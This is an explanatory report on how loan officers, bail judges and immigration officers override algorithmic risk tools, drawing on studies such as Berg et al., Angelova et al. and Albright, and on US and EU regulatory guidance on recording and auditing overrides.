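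The strongest evidence against human judgment comes from a randomized experiment at one of the ten largest auto lenders, reported in *Rise of the Machines*. An algorithm and human underwriters each handled applications, and the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than the underwriters' loans. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones, where their judgment should have been most useful. The experiment compared two separate lending processes, so it doesn't show what would have happened if people had seen the algorithm's answer and occasionally overridden it.

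The gap was wider at thresholds where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. This and the Zhejiang results suggest that pay and targets affect whether discretion helps. A loan officer may earn a bonus for a risky loan and face no consequences if the borrower defaults, while a bail judge gets blamed for a harmful release.

### When a bank forbids overrides

A bank can try to remove loan officers' discretion by making the credit score final. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that did this. The data cover 242,011 applications for consumer loans between May 2008 and June 2010, handled by 5,634 loan officers. The bank rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) using only hard information, such as income, debts and account history. The system rejected any application rated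 worse than the cut-off, and the officer couldn't override the rejection.

But the officer could change the information and request a new rating. Officers had a reason to do this because they received a fee for each loan they made. Their bonus could reach 25% of their salary and depended on the volume and terms of their loans, regardless of whether customers repaid. The average fee for getting a loan approved was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one step better, so officers gained most from getting an application over the cut-off.

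In one case from May 2009, a customer applied for a €4,000 loan. The officer entered monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000, which produced a rating of 12, one step worse than the required 11. The officer then raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. When the officer changed the debts to €19,000, it failed again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

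Some changes to an application are honest corrections. To separate these from manipulation, Berg and colleagues used the fact that the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 without changing officers' sales targets. Before the change, officers ran the score an average of 2.09 times for applications that first received a 14, which passed, and 3.23 times for those that first received a 15, which failed. Afterwards, they averaged 1.93 runs for a first score of 11 and 2.76 for a 12, so the jump had moved to the new cut-off, which honest corrections wouldn't explain.

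Loans that officers had scored many times also defaulted more often within a year:

| Loans | Scored once or twice | Scored more than twice |
|---|---|---|
| May–December 2008, all ratings | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| May–December 2008, final rating at the cut-off (14) | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| January 2009–June 2010, all ratings | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| January 2009–June 2010, final rating at the cut-off (11) | 7.8% | 10.1% |

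When Berg and colleagues looked at each rating separately, the difference was significant only at the cut-off, where a small change in the figures could turn a rejection into a loan. Defaults were also higher when officers made their changes quickly, and when they entered lower costs or debts for a customer. Leaving out a debt is easier than inventing income, because officers have to support income with documents.

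Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted defaults, but the change in rating after officers altered the figures did not. The new figures apparently added no useful knowledge. If officers had altered them because they knew something good about the customer that the form didn't capture, the improvement in the rating should have helped to predict who would repay.

The bank's ban on overrides therefore failed to remove discretion, but the study doesn't show that allowing overrides would have led to better loans. Officers paid by volume might have used an override button just as badly, though the bank could at least have seen what they were doing. Its official records kept only the last rating for each application, so they showed no overrides. The earlier attempts survived only in a separate risk-management system that the bank had rarely used.

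A low recorded override rate can mean that people follow the tool, or that they use their discretion earlier, when they enter the facts. To tell which, an institution has to keep the original entries and every later change, and check whether the changes cluster around the cut-off. Probation officers and child-protection workers can also use their discretion this way when they fill in checklists.

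### What regulators have asked banks to record

In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told banks to set maximum override rates, track all overrides by reason, and measure how the resulting loans performed. It also told them to end overrides they couldn't show to be effective as soon as possible, and to watch override levels for signs that the model was missing an important factor.

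The OCC sorted reasons for overrides into three types. Policy overrides follow a special rule that management has set for certain applications. Informational overrides rest on facts outside the model, such as a large deposit at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on what the OCC called "gut feeling". The categories are useful only if staff choose them honestly and precisely. FICO, which sells credit scores, warns in its *Model Management Best Practices* against vague codes such as "miscellaneous".

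The OCC also recommended a separate override rate for each direction, calculated by dividing low-side overrides by all applicants below the cut-off and high-side overrides by all applicants above it. It objected when banks left manually reviewed applications out of these figures. If a bank sent everyone with a score between 190 and 210 to an analyst, the OCC wanted the bank to use 210 as the cut-off, so that approving someone with a 200 would count as a low-side override.

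FICO suggests that a bank with many high-side overrides, meaning rejections of applicants who passed the score, test whether they are justified by approving a small portion of these applicants and seeing who repays. This costs less than lending to people who failed the score. A court can't easily do the same, since it would have to release people whom a judge wanted to detain.

US guidance on overrides became much less detailed in 2026. On April 17, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 document that was the main US guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change to banks. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, never mentions overrides of individual decisions, although it describes documentation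 as useful for tracking "exceptions". It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), it told banks that they would not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the new guidance. Regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. Banks may well keep tracking overrides for their own benefit.

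Article 172 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets binding requirements for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must document when staff may override the model and who may approve overrides, record each override and the person responsible, and analyze how the overridden loans perform, including separately for each person. The rules concern the risk grade a bank assigns to a borrower, which may differ from the decision to lend. The European Central Bank (2026) lists Article 172 among the rules behind its current guide to internal models.

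Article 172 covers overrides of a model's inputs as well as its outputs. European Banking Authority guidelines, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), also distinguish between the two. In principle, covering inputs closes the loophole that loan officers used at the bank Berg and colleagues studied. But an officer who wants to hide an override will describe the new figure as a correction, so the bank still needs a record of each attempt.

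It is also hard to judge how well each officer uses overrides. In Berg and colleagues' data, the average officer made about 21 loans in just over two years, and about 2.5% of loans defaulted within a year. Even if all of those loans had been overrides, at that default rate a typical officer would have had only about one default every four years. A bank would need much more data to tell whether an officer was a good judge of borrowers or just lucky.

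### Uneven overrides and discrimination

Overrides can lead to unequal treatment even when a lender scores everyone by the same formula. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants just below the cut-off, with the same scores. If officers approve 30 people from one group and 15 from the other, the overall low-side override rate is 22.5%, which doesn't show the difference between the groups. Tracking defaults might not show it either, because all 45 borrowers could repay.

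US law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics, and the OCC's 1997 bulletin told examiners to pay particular attention to overrides. Examiners could compare people approved through an override with applicants from a protected group who had similar scores but were turned down. They could also compare protected applicants whom officers declined despite a passing score with similar applicants whom officers approved. Each time, they would check whether the people turned down were as well qualified as those who got loans.

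A recorded reason helps with this comparison only if officers apply it consistently. If "existing customer" justifies an override for one applicant, an examiner can look for other existing customers who didn't get one. Soft information is harder to check, because an examiner can't easily find all the applicants who made an equally good impression. Even a consistently applied reason can have uneven effects, since favoring existing customers, as the German savings banks did, helps whichever groups already bank there.

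The OCC also warned about helping applicants unequally before scoring, such as by showing only some of them how to improve an application. An officer can create the same problem without recording an override by rerunning the score for some customers until they pass while accepting the first rejection for others.

BankersOnline, a trade website, reported a rumor among bankers that override rates above 10% led at least some OCC examiners to look for discrimination, though no written procedure contained that figure. An overall ceiling would be a poor test because the total doesn't show who gets the exceptions.

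Discretion can also make lending fairer, as some researchers believe it did for child-abuse investigations in Allegheny County. ASU News reports that the loan officers in Lu's experiment made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI.

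## Whether overrides beat the rule: comparisons between decision-makers

Bail courts are a good place to test whether overrides beat the rule, because many of them assign cases to judges roughly at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, and large differences in their results probably come from their own decisions. In the most detailed study of this kind, most judges did worse than the tool and a minority did better.

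### Bail decisions by 62 judges

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges heard in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, and release for everyone else.

| Recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Override rate | Overrides as a share of all cases |
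|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 3,784 detained | 12% | 10.0% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 3,142 released | 54% | 8.3% |
| Both | 37,855 | 6,926 | 18% | 18.3% |

Judges were more than four times as likely to reject a recommendation to detain as a recommendation to release. Protective overrides still slightly outnumbered permissive ones because the tool recommended detention in only about 16% of cases. Overall, judges released 83% of defendants, close to the 85% that the tool recommended releasing, so they disagreed with the tool mostly about whom to release rather than how many.

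Pretrial officers leaned much further towards caution. They recommended overriding the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. The study's figures imply that, among defendants the tool would have released, judges detained roughly 40% when an officer recommended an override and 9% when none did. But judges made about seven in ten of their overrides in favor of detention without such a recommendation.

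### How the comparison works

The city's bail court runs day and night, and judges rotate through the shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge a defendant gets is close to random. Angelova and colleagues used this near-random assignment to estimate what would have happened if the tool had chosen whom to release.

The researchers took a group of defendants below some risk score, such as everyone the tool would release. Some judges released nearly all of this group and others released fewer. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share released against the misconduct rate, meaning the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again. They drew a straight line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This value is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the whole group had been released, including the people judges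 detained. For the defendants the tool would release, the estimate was 13.8%.

Repeating this at nine different cut-offs showed how the tool would perform at different release rates:

| Share of defendants released, lowest scores first | Estimated misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 69% | 11.5% |
| 80% | 13.0% |
| 92% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

The researchers then compared each judge with the tool set to that judge's own release rate, so that preferring a different cut-off wouldn't count against a judge.

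Some judges heard only a few hundred cases, so luck affects their individual results. In the raw data, 76% of judges did worse than the tool. A statistical correction for chance raised the estimate to 90%, because the average judge did worse than the tool and luck had made some judges look better than the tool when they were actually worse.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had picked the same number of people to release, or about 300 extra incidents a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main results in their 2023 working paper and the version published in 2025.

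Luck explained only part of the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When they used the earlier half to predict that a judge would do 1 point worse than the tool, the judge did about 0.7 points worse, on average, in the later half.

Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7% if defendants had been released at random. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate, but it would have raised the number of people getting into trouble from about 5,000 to about 5,600 over the whole period, because many more people would have been free. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the true figure could easily be as high as 15.9%.

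Judges can do worse than the tool at a given release rate even if many of their overrides were reasonable. Of the high-risk defendants whom judges released against the recommendation, 29% committed misconduct. By the break-even formula, releasing this group was worthwhile if misconduct is less than about two and a half times as bad as a needless detention. Many people would agree that it is, since misconduct includes missing a court date. But judges could have released just as many people with less misconduct if they had followed the tool's ranking.

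### What the better judges did differently

To find out what good judges do, Angelova and colleagues compared 19 judges who were more likely to be better than the tool with the other 43. The standard for the first group was generous, excluding a judge only if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the tool. At the same release rates, the 19 judges as a group had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the other 43 had a rate 3.5 points above it.

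The better judges overrode about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal histories. Years of experience, a law degree and political party made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and this was the only background characteristic with a statistically significant effect.

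The two groups of judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the tool didn't have. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the tool's information. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were probably adding useful knowledge. The other judges did worse than their model, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

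Some of that noise came from facts printed on the defendant's risk report. Among otherwise similar defendants, the weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release those with an out-of-state address, and the better judges were 3 points less likely, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. The weaker judges also gave less weight than the better judges to a charge of violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

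Twenty-eight judges answered a survey about how they decide whether to set money bail. The better judges reported giving less weight to race and more to factors such as mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. These results are only suggestive because the survey included so few judges.

Among released defendants, the better judges also ordered pretrial supervision 13 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often, while the weaker judges set money bail 10 points more often. Supervision and treatment may prevent misconduct, so a judge who orders them could beat the tool without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. The comparison can't rule this out, because it treats a defendant's behavior as the same under any conditions of release.

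### How firm the results are

Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different assumptions, types of misconduct and groups of defendants:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved lines instead of straight ones | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
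| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants with a felony charge | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants without a felony charge | 81% | 80% |

In every version of the analysis, most judges did worse than they would have done using the tool's ranking. It is much less certain that most did worse than random release, because the share who did ranges from 14% to 92% across versions.

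The method also assumes that judges are trying to prevent misconduct. The law in this city lets them consider a defendant's characteristics only as evidence about that risk, but judges may still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who worries mostly about violence could score badly on a measure that includes missed court dates. Such priorities don't seem to explain the results, because the judges did even worse when the researchers counted only violent arrests. Weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society gave almost the same result as the main analysis.

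The less accurate judges don't appear to have traded accuracy for racial fairness. About two-thirds of judges had a larger gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk than the tool would have had. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller gaps.

These checks can't rule out aims that don't appear in court data, such as punishing a defendant before trial or avoiding bad publicity. There is some evidence that judges have such aims. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny therefore reduced their permissive overrides, as we would expect if the judges were worried about blame.

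In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large US criminal courts described similar pressures, including heavy caseloads, legal duties and public attention. Under these pressures, they cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify harsh decisions. A judge who does this may override the score whenever it doesn't support the preferred decision. Such an override is weak evidence of how dangerous the judge thinks the defendant is.

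If a judge's overrides serve an aim other than preventing misconduct, the extra misconduct still happens, but better training in prediction wouldn't reduce it. Such training might help a judge who is mistaken about the risk that out-of-state addresses signal.

### Judges and managers who override more often

A simpler approach is to compare people who override often with people who rarely do. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) does this in a study for the research organization RAND. In the study, 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of the tool's release recommendations, while 22% followed more than 70%. Judges often departed from a recommendation because they gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did. A judge's age, previous occupation and district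 helped predict how often the judge followed the tool, but the data did not explain half of the variation.

Judges who followed the tool's recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more often.

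The RAND comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, including people who stayed in jail, so it largely avoids the problem of selective observation. If the stricter judges had used protective overrides to pick out dangerous people, fewer of their defendants should have reoffended. Perhaps the extra people they detained weren't dangerous, or detention may have prevented some crimes at first and led to others later, for example because people lost their jobs. Either way, the protective overrides took away a great deal of liberty with no visible benefit in safety. The finding doesn't apply to permissive overrides, because it concerns only recommendations to release.

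The same pattern appears in hiring, where managers may have a recommendation about each applicant and can override it. According to Angelova and colleagues, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall. If managers had mostly overridden because they knew something useful about an applicant, those who did it more should have hired better people. The comparison is fair only between managers with similar applicants, since a manager with few good applicants may have to override more and will also hire worse people.

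In the bail data, frequent overriding is a weak sign of poor judgment. Each additional percentage point in a judge's override rate was associated with about 0.2 points more misconduct relative to the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An employer or a court might reasonably look more closely at the people who override most, but a limit on overrides would also have restricted the judges who beat the tool.

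### A randomized trial of showing judges the score

The studies above compare judges who all had a tool. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether having one makes a difference. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomized trial of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey also uses. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors couldn't influence which scores the judge saw.

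The judge could require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", which is a signed promise to return to court with no payment up front. The tool recommended one or the other. Results from the trial's first year cover 1,891 people:

| | Judge didn't see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
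| Judge chose cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All disagreements | 30% | 24% |

Seeing the tool made the judge agree with it slightly more often, but it hardly changed how many people had to pay bail, because it made some decisions stricter and others more lenient. It also had no clear effect on missed court dates or new crimes. Weak evidence suggests that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

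The left-hand column gives a baseline for override rates. When the judge had not seen the tool's recommendations, the decisions still differed from them 30% of the time. An override rate of 24% therefore looks more like a judge mostly deciding as before than like resistance to the tool. About 70% of these overrides were permissive, since the tool was harsher than the judge.

### The judge, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone

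Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to ask who made fewer mistakes. They count two kinds: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because a near-random half of the cases came with a score, the share of people who would have behaved on a signature bond should be the same in both halves. That unknown share cancels out when the halves are compared, which leaves:

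difference in error rates = difference in (share released on a signature bond who misbehaved − share released on a signature bond who behaved)

Both shares are fractions of all the cases in that half. According to the trial's published counts, 218 people on signature bonds missed court without the tool and 487 didn't, so the figure in brackets is −269 out of 943, or −28.5%. With the tool, 221 missed court and 484 didn't, which gives −263 out of 948, or −27.7%. The judge's error rate for missed court dates was therefore about 0.8 percentage points higher with the tool, a difference well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crimes either.

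No group in the trial let the tool decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for its error rate. Even so, the tool alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes, whether or not the judge had seen its recommendation. Its main error was recommending cash bail for people who would have behaved without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

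This need not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a tool, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues set the tool's release rate to match each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin tool with its own cut-off, and it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. If requiring bail unnecessarily is as bad as not requiring it from someone who then misbehaves, bail makes sense only for people who are more likely than not to misbehave. A tool that recommends bail for many people below that level will make more mistakes than a lenient judge, even if it ranks defendants just as well. Imai and colleagues likewise concluded that the tool's recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

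The trial therefore gives good reason to override that tool's cut-off, but not much evidence that the judge ranked defendants better. It could also hide some of the tool's influence, because the same judge saw the scores in some cases but not others, and may have learned which facts the tool counts and considered them in both groups of cases.

The judges may also have had different information. In Wisconsin, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from the risk report before the hearing. Hearings there tended to last less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never present. Child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County had details of the new allegation that their tool didn't use, and their overrides seem to have turned out better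 than those of most of these judges.

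## Policy changes in bail and immigration detention

When a government changes what a tool recommends, people who use it often change their decisions, even if its risk estimates stay the same. In 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release most defendants without bail money. In 2017 US immigration authorities stopped their tool from recommending release at all. Decisions moved in the intended direction both times, but Kentucky's judges still overrode about half of the new recommendations.

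### Kentucky's 2011 law

The Kentucky General Assembly passed HB 463, *An Act relating to the criminal justice system*, after the number of people incarcerated in the state had grown for a decade. From June 8, 2011, the law directed judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without upfront payment, either on their own recognizance (a promise to return to court) or on an unsecured bond (a promise to pay if they don't return).

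After an arrest, a pretrial officer (a court employee) interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist, mostly about criminal history. Scores ranged from 0 to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer then telephoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level but not the score. The judge decided within a few minutes. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025).

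The wording of the law may explain why so little was enough. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) set the rule for defendants who pose a low or moderate risk and didn't mention the score. A judge who considered someone a serious flight risk could treat the case as outside the rule, and this part of the law didn't require the judge to write down why. Other parts of HB 463 did require a written order:

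| Case | What the judge had to do | Exception | Written order for using the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate risk | Release without payment up front | The judge finds a higher risk | No |
| Drug charge that could lead to presumptive probation | Release without payment up front | Flight risk or danger | Yes |
| Misdemeanor without injury or sexual contact | Keep bail within the fine and court costs for the most serious charge | Flight risk or danger | Yes |
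| Defendant in jail with unpaid bail | Credit $100 towards bail for each day in jail | Flight risk, danger, or certain violent or sexual offenses | Yes |

The last two rules concern how much a defendant must pay. Only the drug rule, in the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* (2011), required written reasons for refusing to release someone without payment. It covered charges for which the law presumes probation on conviction. The judge had to "document the reasons", but the rule set no minimum level of detail.

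### How judges responded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, measured the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Release without payment became much more common, but judges still often demanded money:

| Risk level | Released without payment before the law | Released without payment after the law | Override rate after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 57% | 43% |
| Moderate | 15% | 31% | 69% |

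All of these overrides were protective, because the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The rates include defendants who paid bail and went home, so they overstate how many people judges kept in jail. The reform also helped defendants less than the table suggests. Stevenson found only a small increase in the share released before trial, along with more missed court dates and more new crimes.

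Before the law, judges' decisions differed from the recommendations it would introduce in 65% of low-risk cases and 85% of moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, the override rates were 43% and 69%, so judges had moved towards the recommendations but still often departed from them.

The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the magazine that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

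We would expect this reversal if giving a reason takes a few seconds and nobody checks it. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that nobody oversaw how judges used or rejected the assessments. But later changes in the law also gave judges more leeway, according to the same article, and Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. Either change could have contributed to the reversal.

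In 2017 Kentucky began using the tool to release low-risk defendants without involving a judge, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*. Judges therefore had no opportunity to override the tool in those cases.

### Differences by race and county

An earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges in counties with a larger share of white residents followed the new recommendation more closely. That difference alone can produce a racial gap across the state, even if each judge treats Black and white defendants the same.

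Suppose a risk tool recommends release for 90 white and 10 Black defendants in one county, and judges there override 40% of the recommendations in each group. In a second county, the tool recommends release for 50 white and 50 Black defendants, and judges override 70% in each group. Across the two counties, judges override the recommendation for 51% of white defendants and 65% of Black defendants.

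County differences don't explain the whole racial gap in Kentucky. Albright found that the same judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. Judges may have treated "moderate" as close to low for a white defendant but as a warning for a Black one. They had plenty of room to interpret the risk level because they heard only the level, not the points.

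Stevenson, by contrast, found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. The two findings are compatible, because Albright studied the bail that judges set and Stevenson studied who stayed in jail.

### A cut-off that judges hadn't chosen

Many of Kentucky's overrides probably occurred because judges disagreed with the state's cut-off. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate and so received the lenient recommendation, but judges had been granting release without payment in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching their earlier practice would have recommended release for scores below 4, whereas the state set the cut-off at 14.

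If judges had agreed with the tool's ranking but kept releasing only the lowest-scoring 32%, they would have overridden 58 of every 90 recommendations, or 64%. The actual rate was lower, at about 54%, based on Albright's estimate that the law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk cases given lenient bail from 31% to 46%.

No single cut-off can explain every override, though. Before the law took effect, judges demanded money from about 40% of defendants with a score of 0, the lowest-risk score, but released 18% of those with a score of 13 without payment. Some of this may reflect differences between judges, since a strict judge might demand money from nearly everyone and a lenient one from hardly anyone. Judges also heard about the alleged offense by phone, which may have given them useful information that the score didn't include.

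A judge who thinks the state's cut-off is too lenient has the same objection in thousands of cases, so requiring an explanation each time won't reveal anything new about the defendant. The state could learn more from the override rate at each score.

### Recommendations and blame

Albright argues that the state's recommendation changed decisions because judges who followed it could share the blame with the state if a release went wrong.

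In Albright's model, judges care only about damage to their reputations. Let *P<sub>M</sub>* be the chance that a defendant released without payment misses court or gets rearrested, and *C<sub>M</sub>* the blame the judge then faces. Let *P<sub>D</sub>* be the chance that a defendant who must pay bail ends up in jail, and *C<sub>D</sub>* the cost to the judge of that detention. The judge demands money when:

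*P<sub>M</sub>* × *C<sub>M</sub>* > *P<sub>D</sub>* × *C<sub>D</sub>*

A defendant who pays and then commits a crime costs the judge nothing in this model, because demanding money looks like the right call.

Suppose half of the defendants who must pay bail end up in jail, and the judge considers blame for a harmful release five times as bad as a detention. The judge will then require bail from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%, so the judge becomes more lenient without learning anything about the defendant.

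In about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013, Albright found that lenient bail became more common after the law for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones. This is the pattern expected if a recommendation reduces blame for judges as well as informing them about risk. Information alone should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level, because the checklist existed before the law and the scoring stayed the same.

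Albright then looked at defendants on either side of the cut-off, whose scores were almost the same. The table shows how much more often judges granted lenient bail to those just below each boundary than to those just above it:

| Boundary | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (scores of 13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low and moderate (scores of 5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

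Part of the gap in lenient bail between defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk comes from the different labels and from the larger share of people with felony records just above it. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 percentage points that can be attributed to the recommendation. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

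This estimate may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. At the second boundary, low- and moderate-risk defendants received the same recommendation, so the gap between them should depend only on the labels. That gap was 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

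Albright also examined misdemeanor cases in which the defendant had no risk factors. A judge should be able to tell without a tool that such a defendant is low risk, but the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing what people know about risk. The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. Albright cites similar evidence from a sentencing study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when officials miscalculated a guideline sentence, the mistake affected the sentence the judge gave.

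The evidence that judges followed the recommendation to avoid blame is weaker. They may have followed it because it was the law, or because they took it as a sign that the public wanted fewer people in jail. Albright offers some anecdotes about blame. Judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after someone given a low bail later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

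### Removing the recommendation to release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people for possible deportation, made the opposite change. Its tool could originally recommend detention, release on bond or release outright, or refer the case to a supervisor. The agency first removed the bond recommendation, according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*. On June 5, 2017, it also removed the release recommendation.

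*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, the tool recommended detaining some people it would previously have recommended releasing. If officers had kept judging each case as before, they would have overridden many more detention recommendations. They overrode only slightly more, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

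An agency can reduce its override rate by changing what its tool recommends, without anyone's judgment improving. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people out of 1,000 and detention for the other 900. Officers detain 60 of the 100 and follow every other recommendation, so they release 40 people and the override rate is 6%. The agency then changes the tool to recommend detention for all 1,000, and officers release 20 people. The override rate falls to 2%, although officers now release half as many people.

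ICE officers deferred to the tool much more than bail judges usually do, perhaps because officers answer to supervisors and judges are independent. Hausman acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effect of changes ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time. Albright's results are better evidence about the effect of recommendations because Kentucky's scoring stayed the same.

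### Whether the reasons mattered

Neither policy change shows the effect of requiring a reason. Kentucky introduced the recommendation and the requirement to give a reason for rejecting it at the same time and for the same cases. Some of the 30% to 40% increase could therefore come from judges not wanting to give a reason, but probably only a small part, because saying "flight risk" takes so little effort. Hausman's study is about what the tool recommended, not how officers justified departing from it.

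Kentucky's drug rule offers a possible test of whether written reasons help, because it required a written order where most other cases needed only a few spoken words. Albright's results don't separate the two groups, and comparing them would be difficult because people facing drug charges differ from other defendants. It would be fairer to compare charges just inside the rule with those just outside it.

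For more direct evidence about paperwork, Hausman cites Mummolo's finding that after the New York City Police Department required officers to document street stops more fully, they made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found contraband. Officers seem to have dropped mostly their weaker stops. A stop isn't an override, since no tool had recommended against it, but the result suggests that documentation can discourage poor decisions more than good ones.

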